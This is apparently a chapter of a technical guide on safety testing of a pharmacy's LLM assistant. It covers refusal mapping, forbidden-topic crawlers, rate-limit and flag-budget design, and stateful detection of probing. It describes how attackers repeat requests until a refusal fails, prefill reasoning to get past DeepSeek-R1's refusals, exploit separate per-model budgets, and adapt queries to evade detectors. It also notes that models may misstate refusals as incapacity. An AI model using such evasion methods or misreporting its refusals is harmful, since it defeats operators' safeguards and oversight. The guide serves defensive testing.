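Separating a general weakness in a language from a weakness on many of its prompts depends partly on assumptions, because the two can look the same in the data. With a conventional method, the estimates of $\gamma$ and $\tau$ had a correlation of 0.943, so the model could hardly separate them. Zhang, Patel and colleagues reduced this to 0.081 by assuming that most prompts have no prompt-specific gap and by choosing 40 prompts that behaved similarly across languages as a common scale. If a language has many prompt-specific gaps, this method may attribute them to the language as a whole.

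## Mapping what a system answers and refuses by scripted querying

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant refuses 380 of 400 dosage questions. The pass rate is 95% whether the 20 failures are spread over all medicines and languages or are all in Bengali, but a fault confined to Bengali is much easier to locate and repair. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) argues similarly that, in capability tests, developers know what to work on when a weak area is described by its task, conditions and required output, while a total score mixes many such areas.

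Enumeration uses systematic scripted queries to map which topics or tasks a system answers, refuses or can perform. The map can also hint at which part of the system is responsible for a refusal. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) compared refusals by topic, found a much higher refusal rate for Claude 4 Opus in biology, and attributed it to Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which are separate filters around the model.

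### Fixed grids

The simplest way to map refusals is to draw up a grid of requests in advance. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) crosses ten sensitive topics with five levels of harm, from clearly safe to clearly harmful. It uses 300 requests and two paraphrases of each, or 900 prompts per model. The levels help show where refusals begin within a topic.

Most cells in this grid contain only five requests, so their results are imprecise. If a model refuses all five harmful requests in a cell, its failure rate there could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence. Including the paraphrases brings the total to 15 prompts, which would lower that limit to 18% if the prompts were independent. Dividing the grid into more cells requires more queries or makes the result for each cell less certain.

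The number of cells grows quickly when the tester adds other factors. The pharmacy might vary the topic, language, customer's role, answer format and tools available to the assistant. With four values for each, there are $4^5 = 1{,}024$ combinations.

A covering array is a much smaller set of tests that still includes every combination of values for any two factors, or any three, depending on its strength. For the pharmacy, 16 tests cover every pair. The three numbers in each cell of the table below stand for the role, the format and the tools.

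| | English | Spanish | Polish | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 3, 4, 2 | 4, 2, 3 |
| Refunds | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 4, 3 | 4, 3, 1 | 3, 1, 4 |
| Product use | 3, 3, 3 | 4, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 4, 1 |
| Doses | 4, 4, 4 | 3, 2, 1 | 2, 1, 3 | 1, 3, 2 |

Each role occurs once in every row and every column, so it is paired with every topic and every language. The same is true of each format and each set of tools. Every pairing of a role with a format, a role with a set of tools, or a format with a set of tools also occurs once. Covering every pair takes at least 16 tests, because two factors with four values each have 16 pairs and a single test can include only one of them. Sixteen combinations picked at random would include just under two-thirds of all pairs on average.

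*TestifAI* (2026), which applies covering arrays to learned models, points out that a pairwise design leaves the remaining factors unconstrained. Suppose role 1 is a parent, role 4 is a nurse, and the assistant gives doses only to nurses who write in Bengali. The table tests dosage questions in Bengali only with a parent, so it misses this failure. The 16 tests include 160 of the 640 possible combinations of three values, and one in 16 of the combinations of four.

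For five factors with four values each, the smallest test set that covers every combination of values for any three factors, called a covering array, has 64 tests. *A Review of Pair-wise Testing* (2016) cites a finding by NIST, the American standards institute, that combinations of at most four to six factors can trigger all software failures. That finding concerns conventional programs, and language models may behave differently. According to *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018), testers typically use covering arrays alongside other methods, such as random testing, because a fault may depend on a combination of more factors than the array covers.

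The guarantee also depends on how the tester defines the factors, as *M³-Test* (2026) explains for questions about images. If the pharmacy treats role and format as one factor with 16 values, a pairwise design needs at least 64 tests and covers every combination of role and format with each value of a third factor. *M³-Test* judges a reduced set of tests by the failures it exposes, since greater coverage doesn't always expose more faults.

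Some combinations are impossible, such as a question about order history when the assistant has no access to orders. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) describes how testers state such constraints. It also lists tools that generate covering arrays, including ACTS and PICT.

These designs were developed for testing software that fails every time the same conditions recur. If a language model fails on only one attempt in ten, the tester has to run each test 29 times for a 95% chance of seeing that failure, or 464 queries for all 16 tests. Each test contains ten pairs of values, so after a failure the tester still has to change one at a time to find out which factors matter.

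### Programs that look for refused topics

A grid contains only the topics its author thought of. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, built a crawler that searches for others. It repeats three steps:

1. **Generation:** The program gives the model a starting term and supplies the opening words of the model's reply, so that the model continues with a list of sensitive subjects. The program keeps the first ten.
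2. **Removing duplicates:** It compares the embeddings of new terms with those of terms it already has. The researchers set the similarity threshold with 154 pairs of terms that they had labelled by hand.
3. **Testing:** The model writes six requests for help with each new term and then receives them as prompts. If it refuses in at least half of the cases, either to write the request or to answer it, the term joins the list and can start another round.

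At the end, a language model groups the terms into topics.

Rager and colleagues tested the crawler on Tulu-3-8B, an open model whose published safety training covers 36 topics. According to the abstract, the crawler found 31 of them within 1,000 prompts, but the paper's breakdown by category adds up to 30, which matches its stated recall of 0.83. Asking the model what it refuses found 28 topics with fewer prompts. Most of the topics that both methods missed are ways a user talks to the model, such as sharing a dream, rather than subjects that would appear on a list.

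Crawling made a bigger difference on DeepSeek-R1-70B, where it uncovered refusals that direct questions had missed, on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. No published list of that model's refusals exists, so nobody can calculate what share the crawler found. The method also needs an interface that lets the tester write the start of the model's reply. In 2025, Claude's interface allowed this, but those of OpenAI, Gemini and Grok didn't.

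The Tulu experiment measures how many known topics the crawler found, but not how many of the topics it reported were mistaken. The rule for counting refusals can produce false discoveries. If a model refuses 10% of requests on a harmless topic, and the six requests are independent, it refuses at least three of them 1.6% of the time, which is enough to put the topic on the map. Among 1,000 such topics, about 16 would appear by chance. Testing every reported topic again with new requests would remove nearly all of these 16. A topic with a 30% refusal rate would appear 26% of the time, so the map should show the measured rate and not just a yes or no.

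### Programs that look for abilities

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) applies the same idea to what a model can do. One model, the "scientist", proposes a family of tasks and writes the code to run and score them. A filter discards proposals too similar to earlier ones. The "subject" model then attempts the tasks several times, and the archive records whether it consistently succeeds or fails.

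With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new task families in 25 groups, at about $0.10 per task. GPT-4o solved a logic riddle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row.

People judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. If that rate holds for the whole archive, about 100 of the 1,330 entries are faulty. The automatic scores agreed well with people's judgments (F1 score of 0.86), but they were slightly too high and less reliable on very difficult tasks, so some recorded abilities may also be false discoveries.

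The map also depends on which model proposes the tasks. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 proposed them for GPT-4o, it produced 2,873 new task families in 46 groups, many of them more abstract or creative. Lu and colleagues suggest using several scientist models and recommend the method as an addition to existing safety tests.

Later systems use earlier results to direct the search more closely. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses that model's uncertainty to choose which capability to test next. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) derives new task families from earlier ones and adjusts the new ones based on how difficult the earlier ones were.

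### When to stop

A search for new topics has no natural end. In the GPT-4o experiment, about 20% of proposals were still new after 5,000 rounds. The tester therefore needs to estimate how much the map is still missing.

Suppose the pharmacy draws a random sample of customer messages and finds 600 refusals on 120 topics, 30 of which appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next refusal concerns a new topic is the number of topics seen once, $f_1$, divided by the number of refusals, $n$:

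$$\frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{30}{600} = 5\%$$

This works because a refusal picked at random from the 600 has a 5% chance of being the only one on its topic. Such a refusal would have been new to someone who had seen the other 599.

The 5% is a share of future refusals, not of topics, so the missing refusals may belong to one topic or to hundreds. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate undiscovered species. Applied to topics, their rough lower bound on the number missing is $f_1^2/(2f_2)$, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the numbers of topics seen exactly once and exactly twice. If 20 topics appeared twice, at least about 22 topics would still be missing.

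*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a guarantee for the estimate's error. With probability $1-\gamma$, the true chance $M$ of a new topic satisfies

$$\left|M-\frac{f_1}{n}\right| \le \frac{1}{n}+2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}$$

For 600 refusals and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is about 21 percentage points, so the guarantee rules out only values above 26%. The formula holds for any distribution of topics, and the actual error is usually much smaller.

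The estimate also depends on how the tester groups refusals into topics. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that unmerged paraphrases inflate the number of items seen once. If ten of the pharmacy's 30 rare topics are other names for common ones, the estimate falls to 3.3%. Groups that are too broad also lower the estimate, because the tester counts new kinds of refusal under existing topics.

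Good–Turing assumes that past and future refusals are independent draws from the same distribution. An adaptive search breaks this assumption because each query depends on earlier finds. A crawler that removes duplicates also discards the counts that the formula needs. Every term in its archive appears once, so the formula would put the unseen share at 100% however complete the map was. The 20% in the GPT-4o experiment describes one model's proposals under one filter, not the tasks that users will bring.

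The estimate sometimes still works reasonably well in an adaptive search. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) ran a fuzzer, a program that generates test inputs automatically, on six open-source programs for a total of 8.2 months. Although the fuzzer used feedback from earlier inputs, the estimates became more accurate as the number of inputs grew. These runs were far longer than a crawl of 1,000 prompts. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that the result applies to attackers with a similar or weaker tool and no more resources than the tester, so a better-equipped attacker may find more.

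The pharmacy can avoid the problem by separating the search from the estimate. It first crawls for topics and fixes the list. Then it draws a new random sample of customer messages and counts the refusals on topics outside the list. If there are none among 600 messages, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.5% for their share of all customer messages, at about 95% confidence, regardless of how the crawler worked.

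A tester who recalculates the bound after every query and stops as soon as it looks good enough can end the test too early because of a lucky stretch. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a bound that stays valid however often the tester checks it. The paper applies the bound to failures, but the method also works for other kinds of discovery.

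It works like a bet that new failures are rarer than some rate $u$. After each test, the stake is multiplied by

$$1+\lambda(u-x)$$

Here $x$ is 1 if the test reveals a new kind of failure and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. If new failures occur at rate $u$ or more, the bet doesn't gain on average, and the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. If it gets that high, the tester can reject $u$ as too large. With $u=5\%$ and $\lambda=1$, this takes 62 tests in a row without a new failure. The full method needs more evidence because it averages over many bet sizes, and over many starting points because the chance of a new failure falls as testing continues.

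Li and colleagues tested their method on records of coding agents and obtained tighter bounds than a Good–Turing bound corrected for repeated checks. The basic method still assumes independent samples. One extension lets the tester choose tasks adaptively if it is known how they differ from real use, and another replaces some human labels with an automatic judge's labels.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends Good–Turing estimation to situations that a test has covered too few times. This is useful for a refusal map because a topic seen once is on the map, but its refusal rate is still almost unknown.

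### A large audit of moderation services

A company that doesn't train its own filter can rent one. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services to map their errors, using four datasets of hateful and harmless texts. The table shows the results for Civil Comments, which contains longer texts with explicit hate speech, and SBIC, which focuses on implied hate and stereotypes.

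| Service | Harmless flagged, Civil Comments | Hate missed, Civil Comments | Harmless flagged, SBIC | Hate missed, SBIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9% | 53.4% |
| Perspective (Google) | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55% |

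All five services missed a larger share of the implied hate. Google's service missed the least harm in Civil Comments but flagged more than half of the harmless comments. Half the texts in each dataset were hateful. On a site where 1% of comments are hateful, even Amazon's 7.5% false positive rate would mean that about nine in ten flags were wrong.

To find the causes, Hartmann and colleagues changed only the words in a sentence that name a group. Sentences about most minority groups received higher hate scores than those about the corresponding majority group, and the effect was strongest for LGBTQIA+ people. The researchers also hid words in misclassified texts to measure how each one affected the score. Words such as "gay" raised the hate scores of harmless texts, while words such as "lucky" and "health" helped hateful texts pass. If the pharmacy rented such a filter, it should check whether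 a customer who mentions being gay still gets an answer about refunds.

Part of the measured error comes from the datasets. In a sample of the mistakes, the researchers judged 2% to 13% of the supposed false alarms to be hateful, depending on the service, and 7% to 12% of the supposedly missed texts to be harmless. Thresholds matter too, since several services ranked texts better than their yes-or-no decisions suggest.

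The word analysis alone took more than a million queries and, for two services, two weeks of continuous requests. The researchers ran the other experiments in March and April 2024 and again that summer, and got consistent results. The services may have changed since then.

### Refusal, inability and poor questions

A map of a system's abilities has to distinguish refusal from inability. When the pharmacy's tester asks the assistant to open a customer's order history and doesn't get it, there are several possible reasons.

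| Reply | Possible meaning | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm not allowed to share that" | The assistant may be able to do it but refuses | Try a permitted task that needs the same ability |
| "I can't access orders" | The tool is missing, or the assistant is refusing in other words | Check the logs and settings for the tool |
| The wrong order, or an unfinished answer | The assistant lacks the ability, or the request was unclear | Add instructions, examples or attempts |

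A model's explanation for not answering is weak evidence of the actual reason. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) counts a claim of incapacity as a refusal, because a model may present a policy as a technical limit. Such claims need their own label in a map of what the system answers and refuses until the tester has checked them.

A model can refuse a question that it is able to answer. Rager and colleagues show that DeepSeek-R1 can give detailed information on a historical event that it normally refuses to discuss, if the tester supplies the start of its reasoning. A map that recorded the refusal as ignorance would be wrong. The developer can avoid this error by testing abilities on a version of the model without refusal training.

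A model's failure to solve a problem also doesn't prove that it never could. According to *LLM Capability Limits* (2026), different methods of prompting, steering and fine-tuning reveal different parts of what a model can do. Lu and colleagues therefore had the subject model reason step by step before answering. Even so, Llama3-8B got stuck in a loop on one logic puzzle and repeated itself until it ran out of space.

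One verified success shows that the system can do a task, but failures, however many, show only that the tester's methods haven't worked so far. An ability map is therefore a lower limit on what the system can do, and better querying methods may add to it.

### Running the map again after an update

A map of what a system answers and refuses describes only the version that was queried. Perplexity, a search company, released a variant of DeepSeek-R1 modified to remove political censorship. Rager and colleagues found that the full-precision model answered questions on politically sensitive topics, but a version compressed to 8-bit numbers refused questions on ten groups of those topics. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had evaluated the full-precision model but deployed the compressed one. The company had fixed the problem by April 2025.

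Updates can also cause changes far from their target. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained a model to refuse harmful political prompts. In the strongest configuration, unsafe behaviour on broader safety tests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%, but false refusals on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%.

The pharmacy should therefore repeat its mapping, including the harmless topics, whenever the model, its instructions, a filter or the hosting software changes. Regular runs can also catch unannounced updates. Because these runs look much like an attacker's mapping, the tester should arrange them with the provider beforehand.

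After an update, the tester keeps the prompts, settings and judge the same and compares each cell with its earlier result. Some cells will change by chance, so the tester first needs two runs of the old version to see how many. Suppose these differ in 40 of 1,000 cells, half in each direction. After the update, 70 cells differ, and 55 of them have changed from an answer to a refusal. If the cells are independent, chance alone would produce about 20 changes in each direction, give or take nine, so the system has almost certainly become more restrictive. The tester then repeats the changed cells several times to find out where.

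Lu and colleagues show that an archive of tasks discovered with one model can be reused to test others. They ran all 1,330 GPT-4o tasks on Llama3-8B without changing the instructions or scoring. Llama3-8B did much worse on tasks with many steps, but the gap was narrower in creative writing. However, the tasks had been adapted to GPT-4o, and a new search with Llama3-8B produced 1,395 task families suited to its level. Similarly, after a major update, a tester needs a new search as well as the old map, because the old prompts can't reveal refusals on topics they don't cover.

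## Testing rate limits

The rate limit determines how many times, $N$, an attacker can repeat a request from one account. Companies usually state their limits per minute, so a tester has to calculate the daily or monthly total.

### Three ways to count

Suppose the pharmacy allows each customer 100 messages a minute. The simplest way to enforce this limit is a fixed window. The limiter adds one to a counter for each message, rejects messages once the counter reaches 100, and resets it to zero when a new minute starts. A script that sends 100 messages in the last second of one minute and 100 in the first second of the next gets all 200 through.

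A sliding-window limiter stores the time of every message it accepts. When a new message arrives, the limiter deletes all times more than 60 seconds old and accepts the message only if fewer than 100 remain. No 60-second period can therefore contain more than 100 accepted messages.

Storing the time of every message takes memory, so some limiters estimate the count from two totals, one for the current minute and one for the previous minute. Suppose the limit is 100 messages per minute, the customer sent 100 in the previous minute, and the current minute is 15 seconds old. Three-quarters of the previous minute still lies within the last 60 seconds, so the limiter counts 75 messages and allows 25 more. This assumes that the customer spread the messages evenly. If all 100 came in the last second of the previous minute, almost 100 more can follow over the next 59 seconds.

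A token bucket holds a supply of permits, called tokens, which are unrelated to the text tokens a model processes. Each message uses one permit, and the limiter adds new ones at a steady rate until the bucket is full. A bucket with room for $B$ permits and a refill rate of $r$ admits at most $B+rt$ messages in time $t$. If a full bucket holds 60 permits and gains one a minute, a customer can send 60 messages at once and then one a minute, for a maximum of $60+1{,}440=1{,}500$ in 24 hours.

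| Limit of 100 a minute | Most in two seconds | Most in any 60 seconds | Most in any 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | 200 | 200 | 144,100 |
| Sliding window with stored times | 100 | 100 | 144,000 |
| Token bucket with room for 100 | 103 | 200 | 144,100 |

The choice of method changes the size of a burst, which matters for the servers, but it hardly affects the daily total. The total matters more for repeated attempts at a harmful request.

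### What the limiter counts, and for whom

A limiter can count requests, text tokens, calls in progress or spending. Several limits often apply together, and the customer has to stay within all of them. OpenAI's *Rate limits* gives the example of a customer allowed 20 requests and 150,000 tokens a minute. Twenty requests of 100 tokens each would reach the request limit but use only 2,000 tokens.

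None of these units is the same as an attempt. OpenAI suggests that customers who run out of requests put several tasks into each one, so a single request may contain many questions. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, one batch can hold 100,000 requests. Anthropic's input-token limits exclude most text that the server has cached from an earlier call. If 80% of the input comes from the cache, a customer with a limit of 2 million tokens a minute can send 10 million. A cap of five calls in progress allows 43,200 calls a day if each takes ten seconds. To limit attempts, the pharmacy has to count individual questions.

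The owner also has to decide whose requests to add together.

| Identity | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| API key | Every request carries one | Thousands of customers may share a key, and one organisation may have many |
| End user | Closest to the person asking | Needs a login or another stable identifier |
| Organisation | Covers all its keys | One heavy user can use up everyone's allowance |
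| Network address | Works without a login | A hospital's staff may share one address, and one person may use several |

OpenAI sets its general limits for organisations and projects. Anthropic sets them for organisations, which can set lower limits for separate workspaces. Neither provider's general limits cap each of the pharmacy's customers separately. OpenAI therefore advises businesses to give every user a daily, weekly or monthly allowance, with a hard stop or a manual review for anyone who exceeds it. To enforce these allowances, the business has to recognise returning users. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends a login and says that asking for a credit card or identity card reduces the risk further.

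Cloudflare, which filters traffic for websites, counts requests per session instead of per network address. Cloudflare's *Volumetric Abuse Detection* explains that this avoids false alarms when many people share an address. It also warns site owners who count by a field in the user's login token to choose a field whose value is unique to each user, because the limiter adds together the requests of all users who have the same value.

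### Why capacity limits are too loose for safety

Most published guidance on rate limits concerns overload and cost. OWASP, an open community that publishes security guidance, lists "unbounded consumption" among the main risks for applications built on language models. In *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, OWASP warns that letting users run a model without adequate control can cause outages, ruinous bills and copying of the model, and recommends quotas for each source of requests. Its examples don't include repeated attempts to get a refused answer. In 2026, OWASP published a new edition of the list, with rankings updated using research on thousands of real incidents (OWASP, 2026). Unbounded consumption comes sixth in the order given by SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

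MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, covers attackers who use repeated queries to refine an input. *MITRE ATLAS Course of Action*, a copy of the catalogue's defences from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, includes the recommendation "Limit the total number and rate of queries a user can perform." The limit on the total matters because a patient attacker can keep sending queries indefinitely under a rate limit alone.

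A provider's standard rate limits can still allow high-volume probing. On Anthropic's lowest standard tier, Claude Fable 5.2 is limited to 4,000 requests, 500,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a minute. If each question takes 100 tokens and each answer 200, the output limit applies first, at 500 answers a minute. A script could then make 1,500 attempts in three minutes and 720,000 in a day. The tier's $500 monthly spending cap might end the run earlier, depending on the model's price, and new organisations may start with lower limits.

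OpenAI automatically moves customers to tiers with higher rate limits as they spend more, and those who have paid $1,000 can use up to $200,000 a month. Tying limits to spending makes sense for managing capacity and credit, but payment is weak evidence that a customer is harmless.

The pharmacy's bucket of 60 permits is much smaller, but it still allows 1,500 attempts a day. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, an attacker has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once on the first day. On the earlier example ASR@N curve, 1,500 attempts per request would succeed on about 91% of requests.

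A rate limit based on normal traffic can still allow many probing attempts. Cloudflare recommends setting limits from the request rates of recent sessions. In its example, 90% of sessions never exceeded 83 requests in ten minutes, but a limit of 83 per ten minutes would allow almost 12,000 requests a day. This method is meant to separate unusual volume from normal volume, not to determine how many attempts are safe.

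### Budgets for flagged requests

A safety limit can count just the requests that a guardrail flags or refuses. Ordinary customers rarely trigger the guardrail, so the owner can set this limit much lower than a limit on all messages. The pharmacy should count flags for dosage questions but not other refusals, such as when the assistant declines to write a poem.

When a customer uses up the budget, the system can respond in several ways, from a short wait to a ban. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes such a sequence for GPT-5. A classifier assigns each request a risk level. If an organisation repeatedly reaches high levels, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. OpenAI may also delay an individual user's answers. When it is highly certain of a violation, it blocks the user's identifier,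 and it currently can't reverse the block.

OpenAI can suspend access to its cybersecurity models once suspicious activity passes a threshold. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if a business sends no identifiers for its users, the whole business may lose access. OpenAI suspends a single user only after human review and warnings. Customers can appeal before the seven-day suspension ends. OpenAI acknowledges that the system may flag legitimate security work, but doesn't publish how often this happens.

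Flagged requests can also lead to closer checks on an account's other requests. In June 2026, OpenAI wrote in its help centre that sending many risky biology or cybersecurity requests could trigger slower checks on every request from the account, and that further risky activity could prolong these checks. The July version, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, no longer mentions this trigger, so testers can't assume it still applies.

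Rising delays affect harmless customers least. Suppose the pharmacy makes a customer wait one second after the first flag and doubles the wait after each further flag. Someone with three accidental flags waits seven seconds in total. An attacker whose requests all raise flags can make only 17 attempts in the first 24 hours, because the wait after the seventeenth is more than 18 hours. The delay has to apply to the whole account, because otherwise a script could send many requests at once and wait for all of them together.

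### The same traffic under different limits

A care home that uses the pharmacy's assistant sends 600 harmless messages over a ten-hour day, and the filter wrongly flags 0.5% of them. An attacker repeats a forbidden question. Each attempt has a probability $p = 0.001$ of getting a harmful answer without raising a flag and a probability $f = 0.9$ of raising a flag. All other attempts fail without raising a flag.

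If the pharmacy suspends an account at its $k$-th flag, the attacker succeeds only if a harmful answer comes first. Attempts that fail unnoticed don't affect the outcome, so the chance of success is

$$1-\left(\frac{f}{f+p}\right)^k$$

With a budget of ten flags, this comes to 1.1%. The table compares the budget with limits on all messages.

| Limit | Attacker's attempts on day one | Chance of success, day one | Chance of success, 30 days | Care home's messages accepted per day |
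|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token bucket of 60, one permit added a minute | 1,500 | 78% | over 99.99% | 600 |
| Flat cap of 20 messages a day | 20 | 2.0% | 45% | 20 |
| Ten flags a day, with a new budget each day | about 11 | 1.1% | 28% | 600 on almost every day |
| Ten flags, then seven days' suspension | about 11 | 1.1% | 5.4% | 600 unless suspended |

The last two rows keep the token bucket as an outer limit. The flat cap slows the attacker about as much as the flag budget does on the first day, but it rejects 580 of the care home's messages. Renewing the budget daily lets the attacker's chances build up. With week-long suspensions, the attacker gets only five rounds in the month, and a person can review the account after the first.

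These results depend on the filter's error rates. If it flags only 10% of the attempts, the attacker's chance of success before the tenth flag rises from 1.1% to 9.5%. If it wrongly flags 2% of the care home's messages instead of 0.5%, the care home can expect 12 flags a day and would reach the budget on about three days in four. At 0.5%, this would happen on about one day in a thousand if the flags are independent, but they may cluster because staff ask about medicines all day. The pharmacy should therefore measure false flags separately for its heaviest harmless users.

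It could then verify the care home's identity and give it a larger budget. Setting the budget as a percentage of all messages would also help the care home, but an attacker could stay within it by mixing in harmless messages.

### The test plan

The pharmacy runs the following tests on a separate copy of its system, with a program that returns fixed text in place of the language model. This avoids the cost of real answers and keeps the tests from triggering the provider's account checks. The owner sets the copy's filter to flag an agreed harmless phrase, so that the tests can raise flags safely. The copy uses a sliding window of 100 messages a minute and suspends an account at its tenth flag.

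| What to check | Test | Expected result | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Send 101 messages evenly within 50 seconds | The limiter accepts 100 and rejects the last | Four servers count separately and together allow 400 |
| Burst at a boundary | Send 100 messages just before the minute changes and 100 just after | It rejects the second hundred | The counter resets with the clock |
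| Simultaneous messages | Use up 99 places, then send 50 messages at once | It accepts one | Several servers read the count before any of them updates it |
| Shared count | Spread ten flagged messages over chat, voice, batches and all models | The tenth flag suspends the account everywhere | Each route has its own budget |
| Restart | Raise nine flags, restart the servers, raise one more | The account is suspended | The count was in memory and went back to zero |
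| Limiter failure | Disconnect the database that stores the counts | Free-text questions stop and staff get an alarm | The software treats a missing count as zero and accepts everything |
| Error messages | Trigger every kind of rejection | Each has the right code, waiting time and next step | A rejection looks like a refusal by the model |
| Harmless bulk jobs | Replay the care home's busiest day and the nightly test suite | Both finish on time without a suspension | False flags or a sudden start stop the job |

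The threshold test also needs a second account. While the first account is over its limit, messages from the second should still get through. If they don't, the limiter is probably counting by a shared key or address.

To compare a provider's real limits with its documentation, a tester should send requests at an even pace before trying bursts. Anthropic warns that a limit of 60 requests a minute may be enforced as one request a second, so a rejection before the 60th request isn't necessarily a fault. Anthropic's Rate Limits API lets an owner read the configured limits programmatically, so the test can compare the system's behaviour with the current values.

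The shared count needs careful testing because providers often separate their capacity limits on purpose. Anthropic's lowest table has separate limits for ten models or groups of models, which add up to 25,000 requests a minute, and batches and fast mode have their own. Separate limits are reasonable for managing servers, but a safety budget divided this way gives the attacker a new allowance with every model. OpenAI's user identifiers don't carry over between its interfaces, so the pharmacy has to send the same identifier through each interface. If the pharmacy's voice service leaves it out, flags from voice calls won't count against the customer.

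The right response to a limiter failure depends on what is at stake. OWASP recommends that an overloaded system keep some functions running instead of failing completely. The pharmacy could keep parcel tracking available through buttons and pause free-text questions. The tester should slow the database as well as disconnect it, because a flood of requests can delay the count. If the limiter accepts messages whenever the count arrives late, it stops working during the flood.

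A test script needs to distinguish rate-limit errors from refusals. Suppose it sends 1,000 dosage questions, the limiter rejects 400, and the assistant gives a dose in 60 of the other 600. The failure rate is 10%, but counting the rejected questions as refusals gives 6%. Both providers normally use the code 429 for exceeded rate limits, often with the number of seconds to wait. The script should also record the detailed error code, because a 429 can have other causes, such as a monthly spending cap at Anthropic, where waiting a few seconds doesn't help. When a customer is suspended for safety reasons, the message should explain how to appeal but leave out the number of flags left, because that would help an attacker plan.

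Automatic retries can produce many flags for one message. OpenAI warns that retries multiply when both an application and the software library it uses repeat failed requests. If the application tries four times and the library makes three attempts each time, one message becomes 12 requests. A customer could then exceed a limit of ten flags with a single question. The pharmacy should give each message an identifier and count its flag only once.

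Bulk jobs can fail even when they stay below the stated limits, because both providers also restrict how quickly traffic may grow. OpenAI advises customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute to add no more than 50% every 15 minutes, so growing to five million takes about an hour. Under the pharmacy's own limits, its nightly suite of 3,000 questions would take 49 hours to pass through the bucket of 60 permits, so the suite needs a separate allowance. That allowance should apply only to the test account and have a cap, in case someone steals the key.

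Owners can also try a new limit on live traffic before enforcing it. Cloudflare suggests this when a recommended threshold is based on little data. At first, the limiter only logs the requests it would have rejected, and the owner checks the log for harmless users before switching to blocking.

### What a limit can't do

A rate limit slows one identity but doesn't check content. If the assistant gives a dose on the first attempt, even a cap of one message a day won't prevent it. The flag budget counts only requests that the filter flags. Someone who collects 50,000 explanations of refund rules raises no flags, and the token bucket only extends the work to about 35 days. A person with a hundred accounts also gets a hundred budgets, unless the pharmacy can link the accounts to one operator.

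## Detecting probing patterns within and across accounts

An attacker uses up the pharmacy's flag budget slowly if most of their messages pass the filter. Stateful detection looks at the history of queries instead of judging each query alone. It can reveal that one customer has asked forty versions of a dosage question, even if the filter passed most of them.

### How a detector compares queries

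A basic detector takes four steps with each message:

1. **Embed:** It computes the message's embedding.
2. **Compare:** It calculates the similarity between this embedding and those of the account's earlier messages.
3. **Count:** It counts the near neighbours, which are the earlier messages above a set similarity. It can also count how many of them the filter flagged.
4. **Act:** If the count reaches a limit, it raises an alert. The system then slows the account, suspends it or passes it to a reviewer.

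Suppose the pharmacy keeps messages for 30 days and sets the limit at ten near neighbours. A script that rewords the dosage question triggers an alert with its eleventh message. So does a customer who asks eleven days in a row where a parcel is. To avoid that false alarm, the pharmacy can count only messages about doses. This requires a program that recognises the topic, an easier task than judging whether an answer would be harmful.

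The method comes from image classification. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a way to catch people searching for adversarial examples, which are images changed so slightly that a person would barely notice, but which a classifier mislabels. An attacker who sees only the labels usually has to send hundreds or thousands of slightly different versions of a picture. The detector encodes each picture, stores the codes for a limited time, and raises an alert if the average distance from a new picture to its nearest stored neighbours is too small. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary training images, sent in random order, would trigger an alert.

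In one paper's scheme, the service cancels an account after each alert, so the paper measures the defence by the number of accounts an attacker needs. It also suggests waiting for a random number of further queries before the ban, because an immediate ban shows the attacker which query triggered the alert. The detector can't catch an attack prepared elsewhere. If an attacker develops a prompt on an open model and sends it to the service once, the service's records contain no pattern to find.

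Later image detectors such as Blacklight and PIHA reject an image that is too similar to any single earlier one. Attackers can learn from the rejections how different their images must be. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that an attack that adapts in this way succeeded in tests 77.63% of the time against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA.

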